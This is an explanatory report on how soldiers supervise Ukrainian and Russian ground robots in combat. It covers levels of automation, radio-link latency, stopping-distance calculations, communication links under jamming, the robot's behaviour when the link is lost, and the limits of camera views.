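# Human-machine interfaces for supervising ground robots in battle

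## What does supervising a ground robot involve?

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a wheeled, tracked or legged machine that travels with no driver on board. Armies use ground robots to haul supplies, bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines and, less often, fight. A soldier directs the robot through an operator control unit, which may be a tablet, a laptop, a game controller or a device worn on the wrist. The unit sends commands over a radio, satellite or cable link and receives video and other data the same way. The human-machine interface is the part of this system that the soldier touches, watches and listens to.

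In teleoperation, the soldier drives the robot continuously, usually by watching its video. In supervisory control, the soldier gives the robot a goal or task, watches it work and intervenes when something goes wrong. Soldiers still teleoperate most ground robots in combat in 2026, while much of the theory was developed for supervisory control. Any claim about what one person can handle therefore depends on how much the robot does by itself.

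### A supply run, step by step

For *We Joined a Secret Ukrainian Robot Mission to the Front Line*, Zakharchenko (2026) accompanied a Ukrainian UGV unit for the Kyiv Post as it took food and ammunition to front-line positions. *UKRAJINA ŠALJE "ERDOGANA" TAMO GDE VOJNICI NIKADA NE BI PREŽIVELI*, a retelling in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, places the crew in the Khartiia Brigade. According to the operators in Kurir's account, they mostly carry ammunition, but that day they were carrying groceries because the positions were running low.

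Suppose such a crew is asked at dusk to get food to a position four kilometres forward before dawn. The crew has to turn that intent into a load, a route and a departure time. Before leaving, the Khartiia operators check the towing and evacuation gear, cameras, lights, communications and loudspeakers. They can drive the robot with a tablet app or with a computer and hand controller.

The operator drives the robot by moving a stick. Software converts the stick's position into a speed and a rate of turn and sends them over the link to the robot, where motor controllers drive the wheels to match. A camera sends compressed video back to the operator's screen. If the operator sees the robot drifting towards a crater, he moves the stick again to correct its course. Each of these steps takes time, so the video always shows where the robot was a moment earlier.

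Besides steering, the crew makes slower decisions about whether to continue the run. Kurir gives two examples, both involving one of the crew's robots, which they call "Erdogan". In one, an aerial drone hit the robot and the link dropped. When the link came back, the operators found that they could still drive the robot home. In the other, the robot struck a mine while evacuating wounded soldiers, but it could still move, so the crew decided to carry on. To make such decisions, the operator needs to know the condition of the vehicle and its passengers and the danger of the remaining route.

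### Steering, waypoints and tasks

The crew could give the same order in other ways. With waypoints, the operator taps the end of the village track, the corner of a tree line and the drop-off on a map. The robot repeatedly compares its estimated position with the next point and steers towards it. This frees the operator's hands, but he must now check whether the robot is where its icon sits on the map and whether the track still exists. Either can be wrong in Ukraine. Ryan (2026) describes heavy GPS jamming around Lyman, where a Ukrainian corps set up radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying. The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026) reports that Russian forces also watch UGV routes and wreck the roads and pontoon bridges on them.

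Task-level supervision delegates more to the software. The operator might order the robot to take food to a position, stay off the open field and return before daylight. The software then chooses the path and speed, avoids obstacles and sends a message when the job is done or has become impossible. This requires very little communication over the link, but the order itself becomes harder to get right. If the operator knows that the infantry moved two hundred metres last night but forgets to enter it, the robot will deliver the food to an empty trench even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

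An operator can mix these methods in a single run, using waypoints on the rear track and driving manually for the last stretch. Manual driving takes the most work. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, describes one such drive in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. In Afghanistan in 2013, he recalls, he spent nearly forty minutes inching a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of the robot's four cameras clearly showed the ground its tracks were about to cross, so every few metres he stopped, switched between the feeds and tried to piece together a three-dimensional picture.

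### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, gave the standard list of a supervisor's functions in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). A supervisor plans, instructs the machine (Sheridan's word was "teach"), monitors it, intervenes and learns. On the supply run, the operator plans by choosing the route and the time, instructs the robot by entering them, and monitors the video, battery level and link strength. He intervenes when he takes over the steering to get round a fallen tree, and he learns when he marks the tree on the map for tomorrow's crew.

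Sheridan arranged these functions as nested loops. Monitoring is continuous, an intervention leads back to new instructions, and learning feeds the next plan. In teleoperation the inner functions merge, because the operator instructs, monitors and corrects with every movement of the stick, which leaves little attention for planning. Learning can also happen above crew level. Ukrainian units record mission results in a software module called Mission Control, and UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) describes how the Defence Ministry uses these records to plan further operations.

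Sheridan's list leaves open how much of each job a machine should take over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed that in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. A robot might point its own camera at movement (acquisition), mark a shape as a probable mine (analysis), propose a detour (decision) and drive it (action), and an army could buy any of these capabilities without the others.

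For decisions and actions, their paper used a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Further up, it lists options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At the fifth step, it acts on its suggestion if the person approves, which soldiers call having a human in the loop. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, which puts the human on the loop. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person. If the operator on the supply run is looking away when the robot proposes a detour, a robot at the fifth step waits in the open, while one at the sixth drives off along a route that nobody has checked.

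Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to decide how much to automate by first considering the effects on the person, including workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The scheme helps to test claims that a robot is "autonomous". TechRadar's *Ukraine is getting ground robots to carry out one of the riskiest* (2026) uses that word for a six-wheeled vehicle that lays defensive wire, but also reports that a support brigade operates it remotely from cover. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a more mixed case. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Kinburn Spit, armed with a machine gun in a remotely operated mount with AI-assisted targeting. Software took over part of the analysis, but "remotely operated" implies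 that a person still controlled the weapon.

### Awareness, workload and tempo

To intervene well, an operator has to know what is going on. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides that knowledge into three levels: perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. On the supply run, the operator perceives that the signal indicator has fallen by half and understands that a ridge is coming between the robot and his antenna. He anticipates that the link will fail in about fifty metres, so he stops to ask for an aerial relay.

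An operator can fail at any of these levels, and each failure needs a different fix. A larger signal indicator helps an operator who missed a drop in signal, but not one who saw it and blamed the weather. Endsley also distinguished awareness from decision-making, since a well-informed person can still choose badly. Soldiers near the front need to be aware of their own surroundings as well as the robot's. Heads-down time, the time spent looking at a device, helps them follow the robot's surroundings but makes them less aware of their own.

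Workload is the share of a person's limited mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. An operator who can steer and answer the infantry's radio questions on a dry track may steer just as well in deep ruts but not hear the questions at all. Someone watching only the robot would see no difference, so good driving is poor evidence that the operator has spare capacity. On a long, uneventful waypoint run, the workload can be so low that the operator's attention wanders.

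Tempo is how fast decisions must be made compared with how fast people can make them. It can change abruptly within one mission. Bidochko recounts the evacuation of a wounded soldier, who survived, near Pokrovsk in March 2026. A Bizon robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. If the 12 hours cover both legs, it averaged 2 kilometres an hour, slow enough for an operator to think over every turn. At some point, a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone flown through an onboard camera, hit the robot, and communications briefly failed.

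An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how little time such an attack leaves. Suppose the FPV drone flies at 20 metres a second and a lookout spots it 600 metres from the robot. The operator has 30 seconds before it hits. At 4 kilometres an hour, the robot can travel about 33 metres in that time. If the warning takes 10 seconds to reach the operator, the robot can travel only about 22 metres to find cover.

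### What ground robots do in 2026

Ukraine publishes the fullest figures on ground robots in combat. Its Defence Ministry draws them from DELTA, the military's battlefield-management system. LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) gives the ministry's series up to October:

| Month of 2026 | Missions, according to Ukraine's Defence Ministry |
|---|---|
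| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

The June, July and August figures are a few missions lower than the ministry's original figures, which UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* listed in September. October averaged about a thousand missions a day.

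These numbers come from one of the warring sides. Crews log each successful mission and earn points that buy equipment, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). This gives units a reason to report successes, but the count leaves out failed missions. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him before a seventh brought him back, and a count of successes would include only one mission.

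The ministry's figures are also hard to reconcile. UA.News relays a separate count of nearly 168,000 ground-robot logistics missions between March and the start of October, but the monthly series adds up to 124,384 for March to September. The growth is more credible than the exact totals. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the number of Ukrainian military units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May.

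Most of the work is carrying things. EFE's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that all of October's missions were logistics and evacuation, while LB.ua reports that "most" were. The clearest breakdown covers a single formation, the 3rd Assault Brigade, where Bidochko says about 95 per cent of tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Trucks can no longer get near the forward positions, so loads pass to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Robots take over that last and most exposed part. The passengers are sometimes civilians. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) describes a robot that reached a 77-year-old woman walking out of the Lyman area in April 2026, carrying a blanket on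 which its operator had painted "Grandma, get on!"

Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, relays a Ukrainian claim that one machine-gun robot held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The robot was remotely controlled. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, describe Ukraine's land drones in general as remotely controlled. They also recount an operation in which two Russian soldiers surrendered to machines whose pilot sat miles from the front.

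The monthly totals do not sort missions by degree of autonomy, so the evidence that people drive most of these machines remotely comes from accounts like these and from field research. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to the summary of its report in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), operators manually controlled the ground robots in the much-publicised robot assault near Lyptsi in December 2024. The think tank found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself.

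### Away from the test range

Supervising a ground robot is harder in battle than on a test range, where the frequencies are usually clear, the operator has slept and nobody is hunting him. Ukrainian crews can choose between Starlink satellite terminals, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays, but Modern War Institute reports that they still struggle to hold a link because of Russian jamming and interference from their own side's equipment. A poor Starlink connection also degrades the video. Kirichenko considers land robots harder to jam than aerial drones, though their links may still fail in the middle of a supply run.

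Operators have to cope with poor video, noise and fatigue. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes a command centre where operators worked from a black-and-white feed amid the din of voices on Discord, a group-chat service. The Khartiia crew told the Kyiv Post that it very rarely works by day, and that rain had helped it bring out a badly wounded man in daylight. Darkness and rain hide a robot from Russian drones but also make its own video harder to read. Operators also tire during long missions such as the 12-hour one near Pokrovsk, and Rivero wants robots that exhausted soldiers can still operate.

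Operators are also targets. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed to have hit 13 Russian drone control points and two places where drone operators had gathered in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Російські ППО та склади боєприпасів* (2026). Those strikes were against aerial-drone units, but a ground-robot crew with antennas and screens in a cellar is a similar target. Operators cannot drive the robot while they are moving or taking cover.

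Most operators have more to look after than the robot. During an evacuation, the Khartiia crew talks with the wounded passenger over the loudspeaker and listens for signs that he is getting worse. If he is, the operators may divert to the nearest friendly position or call soldiers out to give first aid. The driver keeps steering around craters while they decide.

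## What happens when the radio link is slow or broken?

The Khartiia crew can steer round craters and talk to a casualty only while data travels both ways between the robot and the operator control unit. That data can arrive late, unevenly, in too small a quantity or not at all. These faults affect the operator's picture and commands differently, though he may experience them all as a bad connection.

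Latency is the delay between an event at one end of the link and its appearance at the other. If the video is half a second old and the robot is moving at 10 km/h, the operator sees the robot 1.4 metres behind its true position. His commands also arrive late, which tempts him to oversteer. He pushes the stick, sees nothing happen and pushes it further. By the time the picture swings round, the robot has turned too far, and he oversteers the other way.

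The radio causes only part of this delay. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) also counts the time the camera takes to capture a frame, the computer to process it, the operator to respond and the vehicle to act, though it calls data transmission the bottleneck. The vehicle can also cause much of the delay. For *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), researchers drove a real vehicle remotely over a 5G mobile network and found that its steering could lag the driver's input by up to 750 milliseconds, largely because of the vehicle's control system. They considered driving this way safe only below 20 km/h.

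Latency can also vary from moment to moment. In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured delays between 0.18 and 0.55 seconds on a video link in an industrial district, depending on interference and terrain. A driver can learn to turn early by a fixed amount, but he will mistime his turns when the delay changes. Commands sent at even intervals may also reach the robot bunched together. Engineers can smooth the video by holding back frames that arrive early, but this makes every frame as late as the slowest one.

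Low bandwidth means the link carries too little data each second. Steering commands are small enough that they usually still get through, but the video has to lose resolution, frames or detail. If the software doesn't shrink the video enough, low bandwidth also causes latency. For example, if a camera produces 4 megabits a second and the link can carry only 2, the unsent video piles up in a queue, and after ten seconds the operator is watching a picture that is five seconds old.

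When the link is lost, commands, robot data or both fail to get through. A jammer near the front can drown out commands arriving at the robot more easily than video arriving at an antenna several kilometres to the rear. The operator may therefore still receive clear video from a robot that no longer responds to the joystick. If only the video fails, he can still stop the robot, but he cannot see where it has stopped. If the screen holds the last frame it received, he cannot tell from the image whether the robot is standing still or out of contact.

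### Stopping distance

Latency limits how fast an operator can safely drive. Suppose a crater comes into the camera's view. The picture takes time to reach the operator, he takes time to react, and his command takes time to reach the brakes. The robot travels at full speed throughout, so it covers its speed multiplied by the sum of those three times. Then it brakes. If it slows at a steady rate, the braking time is its speed divided by that rate. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, which gives the second term:

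stopping distance = speed × (video delay + human reaction + command delay) + speed² / (2 × braking)

If the video is delayed by 0.4 seconds, the operator takes 0.8 seconds to react and the command is delayed by 0.3 seconds, the robot starts braking after 1.5 seconds. At 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), it travels 8.3 metres in that time and another 5.1 metres while braking at 3 m/s², so it needs about 13.5 metres to stop. At 6 km/h, it needs about 3 metres.

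| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 3.0 m |
| 10 km/h | 4.2 m | 1.3 m | 5.5 m |
| 13 km/h | 5.4 m | 2.2 m | 7.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.1 m | 13.5 m |
| 29 km/h | 12.1 m | 10.8 m | 22.9 m |

The speeds of 13 and 29 km/h come from the mission that brought back the soldier trapped for 33 days. Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* gives them as the average and maximum over a 64-kilometre route. The mission lasted 5 hours and 58 minutes, an overall speed of under 11 km/h, so the 13 km/h average presumably leaves out the stops.

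At low speed, nearly all of the stopping distance comes from the delay, so a faster link would help a slow supply robot much more than better brakes would. If a night camera shows craters only five metres ahead, the same formula limits an operator with 1.5 seconds of delay to about 9 km/h. These figures are optimistic, since mud weakens braking and 0.8 seconds is a quick reaction for someone who first has to understand the situation and decide what to do.

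### Driving with a delay

Zhang and his co-authors measured how much delay drivers can tolerate. Nine people with an average age of 22 used a wheel and pedals to teleoperate a simulated car round a 622-metre course with six turns, both without delay and with delays from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds they drove about as well as with no delay. A lap took 15.8 seconds longer at 400 milliseconds and 40.3 seconds longer at a full second. A valid lap could last no more than about 124 seconds, so the one-second delay lengthened laps by nearly half or more. The drivers also strayed further from the centre of the road as the delay grew.

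The course was a paved road, and the researchers discarded one participant for averaging less than 18 km/h. That makes sense for comparing lap times, but crews in combat usually deal with a bad link by slowing down, or by moving a little and waiting for the picture to catch up. The experiment penalised slowing down and largely ruled out stopping to wait, so it probably overstates the steering errors a cautious crew would make and understates the time it would lose.

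A predictive display is meant to restore the driver's immediate feedback when the link is slow. The driver's computer estimates where the robot is now from its last reported position and movement, then either draws a ghost vehicle on the delayed picture or shifts the picture to the predicted viewpoint. In *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation*, Brudnak made the prediction with a detailed model of the vehicle and reported a significant improvement in simulation. Such a model is hard to build and has to suit the particular vehicle.

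Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, therefore tried a predictor that needs no vehicle model:

rate of change of prediction now = last reported rate of change + gain × (last reported value − earlier prediction for that moment)

To predict the robot's heading, the computer assumes that the robot is still turning as fast as it was when it sent its latest report. The computer also compares the reported heading with its earlier prediction for the same moment and uses the error to correct itself. The gain sets the strength of this correction. In a second version, the researchers blended this heading with one calculated from the driver's steering, using a simple model of the steering alone. They had noticed in a pilot study that drivers were most sensitive to errors in heading.

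Nineteen people teleoperated a simulated Humvee round an 810-metre track with three left and three right turns. They drove without delay, with delay but no predictor, and with delay and each version of the predictor. Both versions let them drive faster, keep closer to the line and steer less, and the blended version worked better. Zheng and her colleagues found no significant difference between constant and varying delays, so variation may matter less than we would expect from the argument about driving habits. But the simulator gave the predictors the exact delay of every message, while a real system has to measure it.

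Their simulator also had an easier task than a real system, because it held the whole virtual landscape and could draw the view from any predicted position. A real system has to stretch an old video frame, has nothing to fill the gaps with, and cannot show a soldier who has stepped onto the track since the robot sent the frame. Even so, crude predictive displays seem to help. Zhang and his co-authors cite an experiment by Dybvik and colleagues in which a simple, low-cost predictive display improved the performance of 57 participants by 20 per cent.

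One method predicts the driver's intended path on the vehicle itself. The driver steers as usual, a neural network estimates the path from the delayed commands and a laser scan of the surroundings, and a controller follows it. The robot takes over the fine steering, but the person still chooses where it goes. At a delay of 600 milliseconds, this recovered about half of the performance lost to the delay, and at one second about a quarter. At 200 milliseconds it made driving slightly worse, because errors in the estimated path did more harm than the small delay.

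### Radio, cable and satellite

Prediction can cover gaps of up to about a second. For longer gaps, a crew needs a better link, and there are many kinds to choose from because each has a serious weakness.

Line-of-sight radio is the simplest kind of link, but buildings, ditches and folds in the ground block it. Rivero, whose bomb-disposal team teleoperated its robots in Afghanistan, writes for Modern War Institute that losing line of sight was the team's most common cause of mission failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

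Russia ran into the same problem in Syria with the Uran-9, a remotely operated combat vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon. In *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, Bendett (2018) relays what Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a military conference that April. The designers had intended a control range of up to three kilometres, but among low-rise buildings operators managed only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two. These reports are fairly credible because Anisimov presented them to specialists as official findings and they embarrassed Russia's own industry, though Bendett adds the words "if true". Bendett does not give the vehicle's hours of use, so we cannot calculate a failure rate.

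Crews can send the signal round or over obstacles. In a mesh network, every radio can pass on data for the others, so a message can take another path when one is blocked. Kirichenko, reporting for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), visited a ground-robot company of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade. Its mesh typically reaches about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter. The company also sends a separate robot forward as a relay. In *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, Pultarova describes signal repeaters that a Ukrainian team mounts on tethered drones 150 metres up. One of the developers told her that the repeaters extend the range of ground radio from a couple of kilometres to more than 40.

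Satellite links remove the limit on distance but have other weaknesses. Pultarova reports that cloud, rain and tree canopy degrade Starlink's signal, and that shaking disrupts its terminals when a robot crosses rough ground. According to the 92nd Brigade's company commander, whom CEPA names only as Eugene, a terminal also needs GPS to find its position, and heavy jamming can cut the link completely.

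Fibre-optic cable carries good video, and a radio jammer has no effect on it. But the robot has to unroll the cable behind it across ground full of wire, wreckage and other vehicles. The cable's length limits how far the robot can go, and the robot may drive over the cable on the way back.

| Link | Range | Bandwidth | What interrupts it | Jamming | How the enemy may find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
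| Line-of-sight radio | A couple of km between ground antennas, according to Pultarova | Can carry video when the signal is strong | Buildings, ditches, ridges, trees | Vulnerable, above all at the robot's end | The crew's transmitter gives away its direction |
| Mesh network | About 7 km, or 30 km with an aircraft, according to CEPA | Shrinks as more radios pass on the same data | The same obstacles, but data can go round | A jammer has to break every usable path | More transmitters to detect |
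| Aerial relay | Over 40 km, according to Pultarova | Shared by everyone using the relay | Wind, or the loss of the drone | Few obstacles shield it from a jammer | Visible, and transmits from a height |
| Satellite | Independent of the distance to the crew | Sometimes as little as 10 megabits a second | Canopy, cloud, rain, vibration | Heavy jamming can cut it | Beam points upwards, so it is harder to detect from the ground |
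| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | Very high | Snags, cuts and breaks | Unaffected | No radio signal, but the cable leads back towards the crew |

Placing a relay some distance from the operators and connecting it to them by cable at least keeps a strike on the transmitter from hitting the crew.

### Starlink at the front

Eugene had his worst experience while navigating for a different unit, which relied on Starlink alone. A teleoperated robot had to carry a casualty along 1.7 kilometres of ordinary road inside the kill zone. The trip took two and a half hours because, as he recalls it, the connection dropped every five metres, which if taken literally means about once every 26 seconds. He attributed the robot's survival to luck and told CEPA that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

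His own company does not depend on one link. The robot it was using for deliveries has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best one. He told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through operator error and one to an FPV drone. This comparison sets one commander's guess about another unit against his own record, and a mission can fail even if the robot survives. Conditions also vary widely along the front. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough ground. The institute also concludes that satellite links need radio backups and airborne relays.

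Even when Starlink stays up, it can limit the robots' speed. Andriy Dovbenko, who heads a Ukrainian defence-technology network, told Pultarova that poor video keeps them to about 10 km/h, so they can spend two hours crossing a 20-kilometre zone where Russian drones hunt them. He would like at least 20 km/h. Doubling the speed would shorten the crossing by an hour but, by the stopping-distance formula, add 8 metres to the distance the robot needs to stop. A crew might well accept that on a clear, familiar track, though not on a road full of fresh craters. Pultarova attributes the poor video to terminals that get as little as 10 megabits a second. That rate would ordinarily carry one high-definition stream, so sharp dips and several cameras sharing the link are probably much of the cause.

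In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, Elon Musk cut Russian forces off from Starlink, the satellite network run by his company SpaceX. They had been using thousands of smuggled terminals. The American television station WSFL, citing unnamed sources familiar with Russian operations, reported that Russia's robots stopped and soldiers went forward in their place. Russian technicians climbed towers to put up relay stations, and Ukrainian drones attacked them there.

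In March a Ukrainian commander described another workaround. He had seen soldiers walking with many of the Russian robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*, which inferred that they were driving the robots from handheld consoles. An escort can see the ground and needs only a short radio link, but he is exposed to the danger the robot was supposed to spare him. Both accounts come from Ukraine's side or from anonymous sources, and neither measures how many Russian missions stopped. Ukraine also depends on Starlink, and on a larger scale. Pultarova's sources estimate that up to 200,000 terminals are active in the country, and Dovbenko doubts that Ukraine could build a replacement of that size.

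### What the robot does on its own

A robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that the robot either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. He does not explain what causes the uncontrolled state, but one simple cause would be a receiver that keeps applying the last command it received, so that a robot being driven forward when the link dropped would keep moving forward.

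Designers can prevent this with a timer that cuts the motors when no valid command has arrived for a set period. At 10 km/h, a half-second limit lets the robot roll 1.4 metres before braking, while a three-second limit lets it roll more than 8 metres. But with a very short limit, the robot stops abruptly whenever the link drops briefly, which would mean hundreds of stops on a connection like the one on Eugene's 1.7-kilometre run.

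Stopping is the easiest rule to build and the safest for anyone near the robot, but it endangers the robot and any passenger. If the robot has stopped behind a building or in a ditch, the link will not come back by itself, and someone has to bring in a relay or fetch the robot. Eugene's company has fitted one of its robots with a hook to tow stranded ones back.

A robot that waits also stands still, but it resumes its order when contact returns, or tries something else after a set time. This suits a brief fade or a burst of jamming, but the order may no longer make sense when the robot resumes it. Having the operator confirm the order first would be safer, although it would keep the robot in the open longer.

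A robot that has recorded its path can retrace it to the last place with a good signal. This works well when terrain has blocked the radio, since the robot had a signal a few metres back, but it doesn't help when a jammer covers the whole area. Without GPS, the robot would have to estimate its position from its wheels or cameras, and the errors would grow with distance. If the estimate is off by 5 per cent, the robot could be 1 metre off its old track after reversing 20 metres and 10 metres off after 200, which could put it in a minefield. Wreckage or another vehicle may also have blocked the way back.

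Continuing without the link can be the best choice if the robot has to cross a short dead spot, or if a casualty will die unless evacuated. This requires the most autonomy, because the software has to steer, avoid obstacles and recognise when to give up. Nobody can stop the robot if civilians appear or friendly troops move into its path. For an armed robot, designers can separate driving from shooting, so that the vehicle can continue to cover while the weapon stays locked until a person is back in contact.

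The right rule therefore depends on the cargo, the route and the cause of the silence, and the crew often cannot tell the cause. The Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 shows how little a crew can infer from silence. Levytska (2026) reports in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* that the crew had driven the robot about halfway back when they were ordered to hide it because so many drones were overhead. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the trees, so they stopped the robot where it was, and an FPV drone struck it.

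The brigade had no contact for 10 or 15 minutes. Its commander reported that they had probably lost the robot and prepared to send up a drone to look. About five minutes later, the casualty called to say he had no "new holes" in him. Soldiers from a neighbouring brigade then took him and continued the evacuation.

The operators could not have told from the screen whether an antenna had broken or their passenger had died. The casualty's call showed that he was alive, and it got through because it did not depend on whatever had failed. One manufacturer has since built a voice channel into an evacuation robot. Euromaidan Press' *This Ukrainian 344-kg armored capsule keeps wounded soldier in constant contact* reports the maker's claims that the passenger can talk to the operator throughout and open an emergency exit himself. The voice channel would have helped the Bizon crew only if it ran over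 a separate link from the video.

### Warning the operator in time

An operator who can tell that the radio link is about to get worse can stop the robot on high ground, call for a relay or choose another road. Many control units show signal strength as bars, as a phone does. The bars show that the signal is weak but not which way to drive to improve it.

In *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness* (2017), Ramviyas Parasuraman (not the Parasuraman of the ten-step automation scale), Caccamo and colleagues put a directional antenna on each corner of a small teleoperated robot. Software compared the signal at the front and back, and at the left and right, to estimate the direction in which it grew stronger. A coloured border round the video showed the result, with green towards a better signal and red towards a worse one. In earlier trials, the estimate correctly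 indicated 78 per cent of the time whether the signal was about to rise or fall.

The researchers then gave 20 people three minutes each to find symbols in an indoor maze that had areas of poor reception. Ten used the coloured border as well as the ordinary bars, and the other ten had only the bars. A run ended if the robot lost contact.

| | With coloured border | Bars only |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols found, on average | 4.5 | 2.6 |
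| Runs that ended in lost contact | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average length of run | 168 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Average distance driven | 8.8 m | 5.3 m |

People with the border found more symbols and did not report significantly more mental effort. However, a difference of two lost runs in ten could easily be chance, and four losses in ten would still be a poor record for robots that carry the wounded. The experiment also did not include jamming. A jammer adds noise without necessarily weakening the crew's own signal, so the border could stay green while commands were failing.

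For battle, an interface would also need to show the share of messages getting through in each direction and how old the picture is. The picture's age is easy to calculate if the robot stamps each frame with the time it was sent and the clocks at both ends agree, which is how Zheng and her colleagues proposed to measure delay. A counter reading "4 seconds old" over a greyed-out frame would keep an operator from mistaking a frozen picture for a parked robot. Crews that use the same track every night could log where the signal fades and mark those places on the map. The log would predict fading caused by a ridge fairly well, but not fading caused by a newly arrived jammer.

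### Needing the link less

A more autonomous robot depends less on the radio link. A teleoperated robot needs continuous video and commands, perhaps several megabits per second. A robot that follows waypoints needs a few dozen bytes for each point and can send back a short report or a single photograph. At 10 km/h, it takes 18 seconds to travel between waypoints 50 metres apart and three minutes if they are 500 metres apart. It could travel between them without contact if its navigation worked.

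Navigation is difficult for a robot that has to drive itself when the link fails. CEPA reports that Russian jamming often knocks out GPS, so the crew steers by landmarks, using video from a small drone flying nearby. Software would have to steer by landmarks using the robot's own cameras, at night. Autonomous machines would be immune to the loss of commands but could still suffer from the loss of GPS, so the claim that they will be immune to jamming, which Pultarova relays from Ukrainian developers' hopes, is too strong.

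Robots driving long waypoint legs without contact would also be harder to correct. In three minutes without contact, a drone team could spot the robot and attack it, or the infantry it was supplying could move, and the operator could not send it new instructions. With teleoperation, he would notice within a second or two that the video had frozen. On a long waypoint leg, silence is normal, so he may not learn that something has gone wrong until the robot fails to report at the next point. The crew therefore has to decide before departure what it would otherwise settle on the way, including how long the robot should wait at a blocked road and when it should turn back.

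## What can an operator see and do through a screen?

Even over a perfect radio link, an operator knows less about the ground ahead than a soldier standing on it. He sees a flat picture from a camera that sits close to the ground and points one way, and he cannot feel the slope or the mud. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the consequences for the US Army. Remote operators of rescue robots struggled to tell whether a robot would fit through a gap or climb over an obstacle. When a robot searching the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001 got stuck on a metal rod, its operator could not tell from the video what was holding it.

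### Why video misleads

Researchers compare seeing through a robot's camera to looking through a keyhole. To look around, the operator has to turn the camera or the whole robot, then remember what was in the earlier view. Chen and colleagues report that a narrow view also makes it harder to judge how fast the robot is going, how soon it will hit something and where a sharp bend begins.

A low camera squeezes the ground ahead into a thin strip. On flat ground, with the camera level, the position of any point in the picture follows a simple rule:

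distance below the horizon in the picture = constant × camera height / distance to the point

Suppose the picture has 720 lines and covers 45 degrees from top to bottom. With the camera 0.4 metres up, the ground between 5 and 10 metres ahead fills about 35 lines. From 1.7 metres, roughly the eye height of a standing man, it would fill nearly 150.

Ditches are worse because the camera shows little of their depth. If the camera is 0.4 metres above the ground and a ditch one metre wide starts 5 metres ahead, the line of sight that just clears the near edge drops only 8 centimetres before it meets the far wall (1 × 0.4 / 5). The operator sees only the top 8 centimetres of that wall and can't tell from this view whether the ditch is shallow enough to cross.

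A single camera also removes the slight difference between two eyes' views that people use to judge short distances. The operator has to rely on shadows, perspective, familiar sizes and which objects block others. In rubble or on shelled ground, few objects have a familiar size. A 20-centimetre stone two metres away looks as big as a one-metre boulder ten metres away.

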